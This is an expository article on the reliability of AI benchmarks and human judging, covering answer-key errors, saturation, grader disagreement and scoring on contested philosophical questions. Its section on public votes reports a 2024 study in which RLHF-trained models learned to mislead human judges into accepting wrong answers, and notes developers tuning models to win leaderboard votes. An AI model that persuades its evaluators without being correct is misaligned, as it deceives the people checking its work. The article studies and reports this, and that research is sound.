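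That is 13 points more than Opus 5 scored on the original exam, but both the model and the questions had changed. Separating the two effects would require running the same model on both sets of questions. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis also made its grading more robust on several tests, including HLE, and scores rose slightly although the models were the same. The scores of under 10% in early 2025 and 68% in late 2026 come from different exams, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast models improved.

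### Selecting questions on which experts agree

Rein and colleagues (2023), who created GPQA and its subset GPQA Diamond, used nearly the opposite method. Specialists answered 65% of one another's questions correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The remaining 26% could include both undetected expert errors and bad questions. For Diamond, the researchers kept questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts missed.

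This filter removes most miskeyed questions. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 submissions had wrong answers in the key. If each reviewer is right on 75% of the sound questions and matches a wrong key 10% of the time, and the reviewers err independently, both will match the key on about 534 sound questions and an average of 0.5 miskeyed ones. The share of miskeyed questions falls from 5% to about 0.1%, whereas selecting the questions that models failed raised it to 20%. Real reviewers may share misconceptions, so the true figure is probably higher.

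The best models' scores of about 96% fit this account. A model is unlikely to match a key that often if the key contains many errors, unless the model has learned the errors too. The 65% figure is a poor human baseline for Diamond because it is the experts' score on a wider set, before the filter removed the questions that experts got wrong. The filter also removed most of the questions on which experts disagreed, so Diamond cannot show how models compare on those.

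GPQA Diamond saturated all the same, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index in September 2026.

### When the answer key is a program

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a fault in a real software project, then runs tests on the model's changed code instead of comparing it with a written answer. OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed. According to Akhtar and colleagues' summary of its report, many of those tasks had tests that rejected working solutions because they were too narrow or too wide. A narrow test might require a particular function name that the description never mentions, and a wide one might check for behaviour that the description never asks for.

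OpenAI also concluded that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the projects during training. A model that has memorised the project's own fix can supply the function name that the task doesn't mention, while a model that is better at programming but hasn't memorised the fix cannot. Flaws that favour particular models in this way can lead to incorrect rankings.

### A change of order on HaluEval

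Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, observed such a change of order directly. They compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper commercial service that returns a verdict and its probabilities but no text. In HaluEval, one of their benchmarks, a model reads a question, some evidence and a proposed answer, and decides whether the evidence supports the answer. On a sample of 240 answers, JEV agreed with the benchmark's labels slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

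The researchers then checked every case where at least one of the two models had disagreed with the label. The checker saw neither the label nor the models' verdicts. The researchers corrected 28 labels, which put GPT-6 ahead.

| Cases | Number | JEV, original labels | GPT-6, original labels | JEV, corrected labels | GPT-6, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV and GPT-6 disagreed | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
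| Both disagreed with the label | 26 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Both agreed with the label | 204 | 204 | 204 | 204 | 204 |
| Total marked right | 240 | 210 (87.5%) | 208 (86.7%) | 230 (95.8%) | 236 (98.3%) |

Of the 28 corrections, 24 raised both models' scores equally, by 10 points, and left their order unchanged. The other four reversed the order. In all four cases, GPT-6 was right and the original label matched JEV's wrong answer. The original labels were correct in four of the eight cases where only GPT-6 was right, and in both cases where only JEV was right.

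Li and colleagues warn that their audit was selective and did not validate the corrected labels. They checked only 6 of the 204 cases in which both models had agreed with the label. Any errors among the rest would make both corrected scores too high but could not change the order, because the two models gave the same verdict in all of those cases. A bigger concern is that the reversal depends on four labels. A member of the research team made the initial decisions, an AI model did a separate review, and one of the paper's authors settled the differences.

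The original two-answer lead could also have been due to chance. On a larger set of 3,000 HaluEval answers, GPT-6 led 88.4% to 87.3% even with the uncorrected labels. Correcting the labels made little difference where the gap was wide. On 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which tests judgements about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, GPT-6 led by 14.6 points before the audit and 16.0 points after it. The audit supports trusting a large lead even when the answer key contains errors, but not a lead of one or two points when scores are near the maximum.

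Across three benchmarks, Li and colleagues also found 311 items that at least 10 of 13 other models had got wrong. JEV and GPT-6 each matched the labels on just 9.6% of these, though each item had only two options and random guessing would match about half. Mistakes common to many models could produce such a low score, but the researchers consider many of the labels questionable. Selecting questions that current models fail, as HLE did, would keep items like these in a benchmark.

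### FrontierMath: saturation with answers that can be checked

A low score does not always mean that the answer key is bad. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems with definite answers, such as a particular large number, so a program can check a model's response. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate work to the early stages of research, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that AI had not yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

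Tier 4 saturated because models solved the problems. If a mathematician doubts a recorded answer, specialists can check the derivation until they find the mistake, so disagreement need not last. When the answer is a large number, two independent mistakes will almost never produce the same answer, as they easily could on a question with two options. A match is therefore strong evidence that both the model and the key are right, unless the model has seen the recorded answers. By the same reasoning, a score of 97.6% leaves room for very few errors in the key.

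The best scores on Tier 4 and HLE were both below 10% at the start of 2025 or soon after, and Tier 4, which tests research mathematics, saturated first. One likely reason is that HLE's answer key contains errors. Another is that HLE asks for many obscure facts, which a model cannot work out by reasoning. Neither reason implies that HLE's questions are harder for models than research mathematics.

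Tier 4 is now about as uninformative as GPQA Diamond for comparing the best models. The rise to 97.6% is still good evidence of rapid progress over those 14 months. It does not show whether progress sped up or slowed down, because nobody has established that equal gains in score reflect equal gains in ability.

### Replacing the old kind of test

Epoch AI invites benchmark makers to relax four features of their tests: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading and human superiority. Relaxing some of these does not make the answers more open to dispute. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product, then asked models to find the step in the instructions that first used each piece. Top models scored about 40% in May 2026, though people could probably finish in well under half an hour. The task uses images, but the instructions still settle the answer.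 A program can also test the results of a longer task, such as writing a C compiler that works as well as commonly used ones.

For tests that give up easy grading, Epoch AI recommends using institutions where people already judge one another's work. It cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. It also suggests entering models for best-paper awards and short-story contests. Olympiad judges can point to the line where a proof fails, but two literary juries may prefer different stories without either making a mistake. Such contests cover abilities that an exam leaves out, but they bring back the disagreement that an answer key was supposed to avoid.

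Tasks beyond human experts avoid that difficulty if a program can check the results. FrontierMath: Open Problems works this way, and so do optimisation tasks such as making a numerical program run faster. An optimisation test remains useful after a model beats the best human result, because a faster program would still score higher.

Stricter scoring, which is not on Epoch AI's list, can make easy questions useful again. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. On single attempts, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success over repeated attempts and closely related versions, the same models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. This widened the gap between the highest and lowest scores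 from 2 points to about 12, using questions whose answers anybody can check. However, the test measures reliability on simple tasks, so it cannot replace a test of expert knowledge.

### The cost of hard questions

Tests of expert knowledge still need new questions with accurate answers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that such questions become more expensive as models improve and that the market will supply too few of them. They define the validity of a benchmark, B, as a sum over its questions:

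B = Σ ωⱼ φ(θⱼ − c)(1 − zⱼ).

Here θⱼ is the difficulty of question j, c is the ability of frontier models, and ωⱼ is the question's weight. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability, since a question that every model or no model answers correctly does not distinguish between them. The last factor, in which zⱼ ranges from 0 to 1, reduces the contribution of a question that developers have tuned their models for or that appears in training data. As c rises, the easy questions stop contributing, and only new questions near the models' level can restore B.

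Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster as it gets harder, because fewer people can write it. They also assume that a private benchmark maker receives only a fraction α of the benefit to society. Suppose an investment I is worth 10I − I²/2 to society and costs I²/2. Society does best when the value of one more unit equals its cost, so 10 − I = I and the ideal investment is 5. A company that receives a fifth of the benefit stops where 0.2(10 − I) = I, at about 1.7, which is a third of the ideal.

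The conclusion depends on assumptions, including the steepening cost, which has not been measured. But it fits what is known about HLE. A prize pool averaging $200 a question and a few minutes of review produced 2,500 hard questions but not a reliable answer key. The formula for B also omits the audits' finding that errors in the key are concentrated among the questions models fail, which look like the most informative ones. Some of a benchmark's budget may therefore be better spent on having specialists check existing questions than on harder ones.

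Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding, independent oversight and a protected pool of questions, with open procedures for writing and marking them. Protecting the questions would slow memorization, but it would also make errors harder for outsiders to find. FutureHouse and the physicists who audited HLE could find errors because they had access to its questions and answers. Outside specialists would need similar access to check a protected pool.

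## Evidence from human judges

People can compare models without an answer key by reading their answers side by side and choosing the better one. Researchers organise this in two main ways. In a public vote, anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and pick a favourite. In blind professional grading, professionals compare unlabelled work on a realistic task from their own field. Votes are quick to collect in large numbers, and voters know what they wanted from their own questions. Professionals cost far more, but they can check the figures and read the sources.

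Goedecke's worry about outclassed judges applies to both designs. Once both answers are about as good as the judge's own would be, the judge's choice depends more on taste and presentation. A strong preference still shows what people like, which matters to a company that sells a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about which model is more capable.

### Grading against professionals' work

OpenAI built its benchmark GDPval around professional graders. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an audio technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band and show where every microphone and loudspeaker goes.

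For 220 of the tasks, graders compared a model's work with that of a professional in their own occupation, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Presentation also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so which one ranks higher depends partly on how much a grader cares about each. A prompt that mostly addressed formatting raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points.

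Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting partial agreement. A grade is 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's, and 0.5 if they called a tie. The agreement between grades H₁ and H₂ is 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, so a tie and a preference for either side count as half agreement. Graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would average 56% agreement.

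Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Chance agreement explains some of this. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who voted at random in those proportions would agree about 78% of the time (0.125² + 0.875²), compared with 50% for a model that wins half its comparisons. Agreement can therefore fall as models approach the professional standard, even if the graders are as careful as before.

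### What a win rate above 50% means

A model's win rate alone does not show how its performance varies across tasks. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons with professionals could be clearly better on 60% of tasks and clearly worse on the rest, in which case graders would always agree. Or the model and the professional could be so close on every task that each grader prefers the model's work with a probability of 0.6. Two graders would then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. An employer deciding which tasks to give to a model would want to know which case applies.

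The usual figure also counts ties in the model's favour. A model with 40 wins, 15 ties and 45 losses scores 55%, even though graders preferred the professional's work more often than the model's. The figure does not distinguish a slightly worse report from a dangerous one either. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, a category that included giving the wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In 23% of their ratings, they thought the model's work was better.

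Six months later, models had win-or-tie rates well above 50%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 82.3% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. It does not specify whether professionals or OpenAI's automated grader made the comparisons. The difference matters because, in the original study, the automated grader agreed with experts only 66% of the time and was less reliable on work by OpenAI's own strongest models.

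These rates are good evidence that graders usually found the models' work at least as good as a professional's on well-specified tasks, but much weaker evidence about which model is best. With 220 tasks, a rate of 83% has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro scored below the ordinary GPT-5.5 and about the same as GPT-5.4 Pro, although OpenAI's early testers had found its answers more accurate and comprehensive than GPT-5.4 Pro's.

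More comparisons would reduce the random error, but win rates would still not measure how much better one report is than another. If the quality of a professional's report is 50 on some scale, model A's is 60 and model B's is 90, a perfect grader would give both models a win rate of 100%. For the same reason, win rates are a poor guide to the speed of progress. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the performance of OpenAI's models on GDPval had risen roughly linearly over time, but a win rate must level off as it nears 100%, even if models keep improving at the same pace.

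Patwardhan and colleagues suggested replacing the professional's work with that of increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis does something similar in GDPval-AA, which compares models' work directly, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists ratings from that test. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of d points implies an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

On the current table, Claude Opus 5.5 has 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. The ten-point lead over Kimi implies that Opus 5.5 should win about 51% of their comparisons, and each rating has an error margin of about 26 points either way. The top three are therefore too close for this test to rank. The judge changed along with the opponent. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the first version used Gemini 3 Pro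 to choose the winner, so its ratings were no longer evidence from human judges.

### Physicians and HealthBench

In HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, physicians write criteria for a good answer to a health question. To test the grading, other physicians judged whether a model's answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, typically two for each case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, which implies agreement of about 77%. OpenAI had reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and a model, so the two analyses must have counted agreement differently.

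Much of the 77% agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians also found that the answer met the criterion in 77% of their judgements. Two physicians who gave that verdict at random, at the same rate, would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The actual disagreement rate was 23%, a little over a third lower.

When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few outliers do not explain the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Writing cases more clearly and completely should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation.

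Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, since the researchers measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who passed it. The pattern weakened but remained when they left out the judgement they were trying to predict. When two strong models both meet the obvious criteria, the borderline answers decide their ranking, and a second physician is most likely to reverse the verdict on those answers.

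OpenAI's successor, *HealthBench Professional*, has three or more physicians write and adjudicate the criteria for each conversation. This holds every model to the same standard, but the final criteria do not show how much the physicians disagreed before settling on them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. As in the chest X-ray comparison, some of the model's lead could come from matching the panel's opinions more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

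### Public votes, style and length

Public votes had earlier needed an adjustment for answer length. The best-known ranking based on such votes, Chatbot Arena, began at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors send a prompt to two randomly chosen anonymous models and pick the response they prefer, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings (Willison, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, 2025). In August 2024, LMSYS, the group behind the site, investigated why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed once the group controlled for answer length and for markdown, the formatting that produces headings, bold text and lists.

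The correction adds a term for style to the usual model of a vote. If P is the probability that model A's answer beats model B's, then

log[P / (1 − P)] = (θ_A − θ_B) + β(x_A − x_B),

where θ is a model's strength, x is the length of its answer and β is how strongly voters favour length. Suppose A's longer answers win 60% of the votes. The left-hand side is then log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the difference in length alone accounts for 0.41, the two models are equally strong. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a second public ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

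Such a correction can go too far. An answer may be longer because it includes a useful explanation, and the formula would count part of that merit as style. The correction also misses features that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in more expensive kinds of human judging, cites an Arena voter who preferred an answer that wrongly equated the size of a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) with that of a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). A single vote does not show how often this happens, but adjusting for length would not have corrected it.

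Developers can also train models to win votes. In April 2025, Arena's operators complained that Meta had not made it clear that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that relying on one leaderboard may lead companies to improve their ranking without improving their models.

In a 2024 experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. They then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. Training made the judges more likely to accept the models' answers, but it did not make the answers correct more often. Judges accepted wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points on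 questions about a long text and about 18 on programming problems. The result shows that a model's approval rate can rise without any gain in accuracy, though the size of the effect may be different now, because the models were far weaker than today's and the judges had little time.

Expert voters might be harder to mislead. In November 2025, Arena introduced a ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared this ranking with the general one for 139 models and concluded that it separates the best models more clearly. Scale Labs found that voters' professions significantly affected the rankings on its own site. For coding, software engineers and non-experts preferred different families of models.

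These findings may be partly or wholly due to experts asking different questions, rather than judging answers differently. Scale Labs' engineers asked about infrastructure and security, while non-experts asked more about AI models and data tools. One model may be better at the engineers' questions. Researchers would have to show both groups the same pairs of answers to separate the two explanations.

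### Research, where experts disagree about quality

A research paper is harder to judge than a stage plan, because it should contain something its readers don't already know. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) summarises two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

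Those two results are consistent if each committee accepts about 25 papers in 100. If 12 or 13 of those papers are the same, each committee also accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects, for a total of about 25 disagreements. Committees that picked 25 papers at random would disagree on 37 or 38. Expert review therefore produced about a third less disagreement than chance would, much as in HealthBench.

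A single acceptance is weak evidence that an AI system can do research, because reviewers sometimes accept poor papers. If a poor paper has a one in ten chance of getting in, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and it need not disclose the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had written those submissions to grade the results as conference reviewers would.

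Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the second was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. It spent six days on each, with $3,000 of model use, web access and powerful processors for experiments. It completed the engineering almost entirely without help, and the authors found a few minor results interesting, but they rejected both of its papers. They gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and were confident in their verdicts.

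The judges pointed to specific failures. On the first question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. On the second, it tested a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

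The verdicts are fairly strong evidence that these two papers were poor, because anyone can check that the failure of six signals does not rule out a seventh that works. AI reviewers had also raised many of the same criticisms before the authors saw the work. The judges were not yet assessing work above their own level.

The verdicts are weaker evidence of how far agents are from human researchers. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own approaches, and were co-authors of the study. No human team received the same questions and six days to answer them, and nobody mixed the agents' papers with human ones for blind grading. The conference also rejects most human submissions, so the low scores and the reasons for them are more informative than the rejections.

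Kirgis and colleagues point out that their AI reviewers may have recognised poor work or simply rejected everything, since no good paper was available to test them on. The same is true of the human graders, whose two rejections do not show whether they would have recognised an excellent AI paper, especially one that took a different approach from theirs. The rejections also do not show how fast agents are improving, because a later model could be much better and still fall below the standard for acceptance. Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the best models.

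### Professions that already mark one another's work

The official marking of AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad avoided several of these difficulties. Epoch AI notes that the competition had developed its marking over decades. The AI companies did not choose the criteria, and the solutions could be compared with students' marks on the same problems. The judges did not need to be better mathematicians than the contestants, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding it.

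Judges with an established practice can still disagree. NeurIPS also has written criteria and long experience, but its committees disagreed about a quarter of the papers. Olympiad judges mainly decide whether an argument is valid, while conference reviewers must also decide whether a result is new and important.

Conferences could measure how much reviewer disagreement affects the scores of AI-written papers by repeating the two-committee experiment with such papers included. Both committees would review the same mix of human and AI submissions without knowing which were which. If the AI papers scored half a point below the human ones, organisers could check whether the gap differs between the two committees by as much as half a point.

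## Evidence from questions on which experts remain divided

Some questions have divided experts for generations and may never have an agreed answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question "conceptual" if nobody has access to the correct answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most of philosophy fits this description, and much of public policy fits it in part. For example, whether to raise a minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would be lost, which economists can study, and partly on how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for better pay, which data cannot settle.

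*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports how 1,785 professional philosophers answered such questions in late 2020. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each view.

| Question | Most popular view | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a knowable world outside the mind? | Yes (80%) | Idealism (7%), scepticism (5%) |
| Is there a God? | No (67%) | Yes (19%) |
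| Do people have free will? | Yes, and determinism would not rule it out (59%) | Yes, but determinism would rule it out (19%); no (11%) |
| Which ethical theory is right? | Virtue ethics, based on character (37%) | Deontology, based on duties (32%); consequentialism, based on outcomes (31%) |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes (39%) | Take one box (31%) |

In Newcomb's problem, you may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Instead of choosing one box or both, 30% of philosophers gave some other response, such as being undecided.

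Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of its questions come from English-language traditions, so a different sample might divide differently. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly runs a similar survey of economists, asking a panel how much they agree with statements about policy and how confident they are. The confidence ratings help distinguish a panel that is split from one that is unsure.

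### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. Someone comparing two models' answers to a contested question is often in the same position. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, describes two broad options, assessing the question yourself or assessing the reliability of the people answering it. The first is unpromising because the experts know much more about the question, so Goldman looks for evidence of reliability and discusses five sources of it.

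One source of evidence is the experts' arguments. A novice usually can't check the technical premises, but may notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other never does. Goldman treats this as some evidence of greater expertise. With models, you could have two of them criticise each other's answers and count the objections left unanswered. But a language model can produce a fluent reply, good or bad, to almost any objection. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also seem better informed than they are.

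A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. This helps only if those experts are not simply repeating one another. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X(H) and Y(H) mean that experts X and Y believe it. Learning both opinions multiplies the odds on H by

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H)].

Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe H, and each is four times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. If they form their opinions independently, each opinion multiplies the odds by 4, so even odds become 16 to 1. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y's opinion adds no evidence and the odds are only 4 to 1. They would still be 4 to 1 if a thousand people believed whatever X believes.

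Models that learn from much the same text may resemble those followers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models tested agreed on about half of 119 positions on subjects such as human nature and society. To count their opinions separately, you would need reason to think one model would have rejected a false view even when the others accepted it.

Third parties can also vouch for an expert, through ratings or credentials such as a degree. A model's nearest equivalents are its benchmark scores and the reports of outside testers. As Goldman points out, credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. In a divided field, an exam written by consequentialists might favour a model that reasons as they do. A person's degree also tends to indicate abilities that its exams did not test, but it is less safe to infer untested abilities in a model, because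 its strengths may not go together the way a person's do.

Evidence of interests and biases is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model's developer has interests too, for instance in how governments regulate AI. You could test for bias by asking a model the same question about its developer and about a rival, or by changing the opinion the user states. These tests work less well if every developer has the same interest, because there may be no unbiased model to compare against.

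Goldman suggests that a track record may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, even if a novice cannot tell how. Testing a model this way requires recording its answers before the outcome is known, as forecasting contests do. No comparable observation will settle questions about free will or Newcomb's problem. The closest substitute is a model's record on related questions with known answers, and using it assumes that the same skill applies to both kinds of question.

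### Matching expert opinion

Researchers have mostly scored models on contested moral questions as if those questions had known correct answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. In 52, researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, which might come from experts or people recruited online. Only 10 studies assessed whether a judgement was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

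As with the chest X-rays, a model can outscore individual experts by predicting the majority view. If we exclude ethical theory, where respondents could choose several answers, a randomly chosen philosopher would match the most popular views in the table about 61% of the time, while a model that had memorised the survey would match all of them. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether people have free will, from secondary questions about the existing arguments and what prominent researchers make of them, and scoring a model by its agreement with the majority tests only a secondary question.

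Majority answers may also contradict one another, as Snoswell and colleagues warn. Suppose that three ethicists answer three questions about eating meat.

| | Does animal suffering matter morally? | If it does, is eating meat wrong? | Is eating meat wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethicist B | Yes | No | No |
| Ethicist C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

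Each ethicist is consistent, but the majority accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model would score 100% by giving the majority's contradictory answers, and would lose a mark if it changed one to make them consistent.

Scoring a model on how closely it matches the whole distribution of expert opinion avoids treating the largest group as correct. For Newcomb's problem, a model could assign a percentage to each answer and be scored on the overlap with philosophers' views, which are 39% for two boxes, 31% for one box and 30% for other responses. Matching those figures exactly would score 100%, while assigning 95% to one box and 5% to two boxes would score 31 + 5 = 36%. If philosophers later agreed that taking one box is right, the model that favoured one box would have scored poorly for reaching the right answer before them. The score also penalises confidence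 in the popular answer, since a model that assigned 100% to two boxes would get only 39%.

A model can closely match the distribution of expert opinion without reasoning about the problem. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), a study of models that impersonate groups of experts, notes that language models mainly reflect the views in their training text. Matching the distribution is therefore a reasonable test for a model that has to report what a profession believes. It cannot measure progress beyond the profession, because the profession's current opinion defines the highest score.

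### Ratings of moral advice

Another approach is to have people rate the advice itself. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Scientific American reports that 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution because ethical dilemmas typically have no clear right or wrong answers.

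Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, repeated the comparison with more qualified judges. They tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after the model's release, whereas GPT-4o's training data might have included some of the columns in the earlier study. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The judges were 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online, and none of them knew who had written which advice.

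Some judges rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). Other judges saw both replies and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57% of the time overall (59.6% among online recruits, 55.5% among experts and 51.3% among students). The expert sample was so small that experts' underlying preference for GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

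In a second experiment with 642 people, 46.3% of choices favoured Appiah when the source was hidden and 53.2% when it was labelled. Labelling the source therefore raised Appiah's share by about 7 points, as much as GPT-4's lead over an even split in the first experiment.

These results are good evidence that people find a model's moral advice about as useful as a well-known philosopher's, but weak evidence about whether the advice is right, since the judges had no more access to the right answer than Appiah did. The test also leaves little room to measure later progress, because GPT-4, from 2023, had already matched Appiah's advice in usefulness.

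### Grading the argument instead of the conclusion

People who disagree about a conclusion may still agree on how strong an argument about it is. Someone who accepts utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the most total welfare, can admit that one objection is serious and another irrelevant. Cooper and colleagues used this idea to build a dataset of 951 critiques of short texts on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several points, including whether it attacked something central, whether the attack succeeded and whether its claims were correct. They also gave it an overall score.

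In one text, the writer claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because you can report a moral belief without endorsing it. A better critique locates the "ought" in the second premise, which implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to do. Three raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters gave the better critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

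The researchers compared models on pairs of critiques of the same text. A model's loss was zero if it ranked a pair in the same order as the human rater, and otherwise was the difference between the two human scores. GPT-5 had the lowest average loss at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, had losses of 0.146 and 0.148, and random ratings had a loss of 0.173. The margins of error were nearly 0.02, so the newer models were clearly better than the older ones, but the order of the top three was uncertain. Opus 4.1 did better than o3-pro on another measure, which compared the ratings directly.

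Models did about as well with a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering, as without it. For Opus 4.1, thinking reduced the loss from 0.090 to 0.086, while for Claude Sonnet 4 it raised the loss from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill does not carry over. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of 46 tasks about arguments, points to a similar weakness. Of the five skills it covers, judging an argument's quality was the hardest for models.

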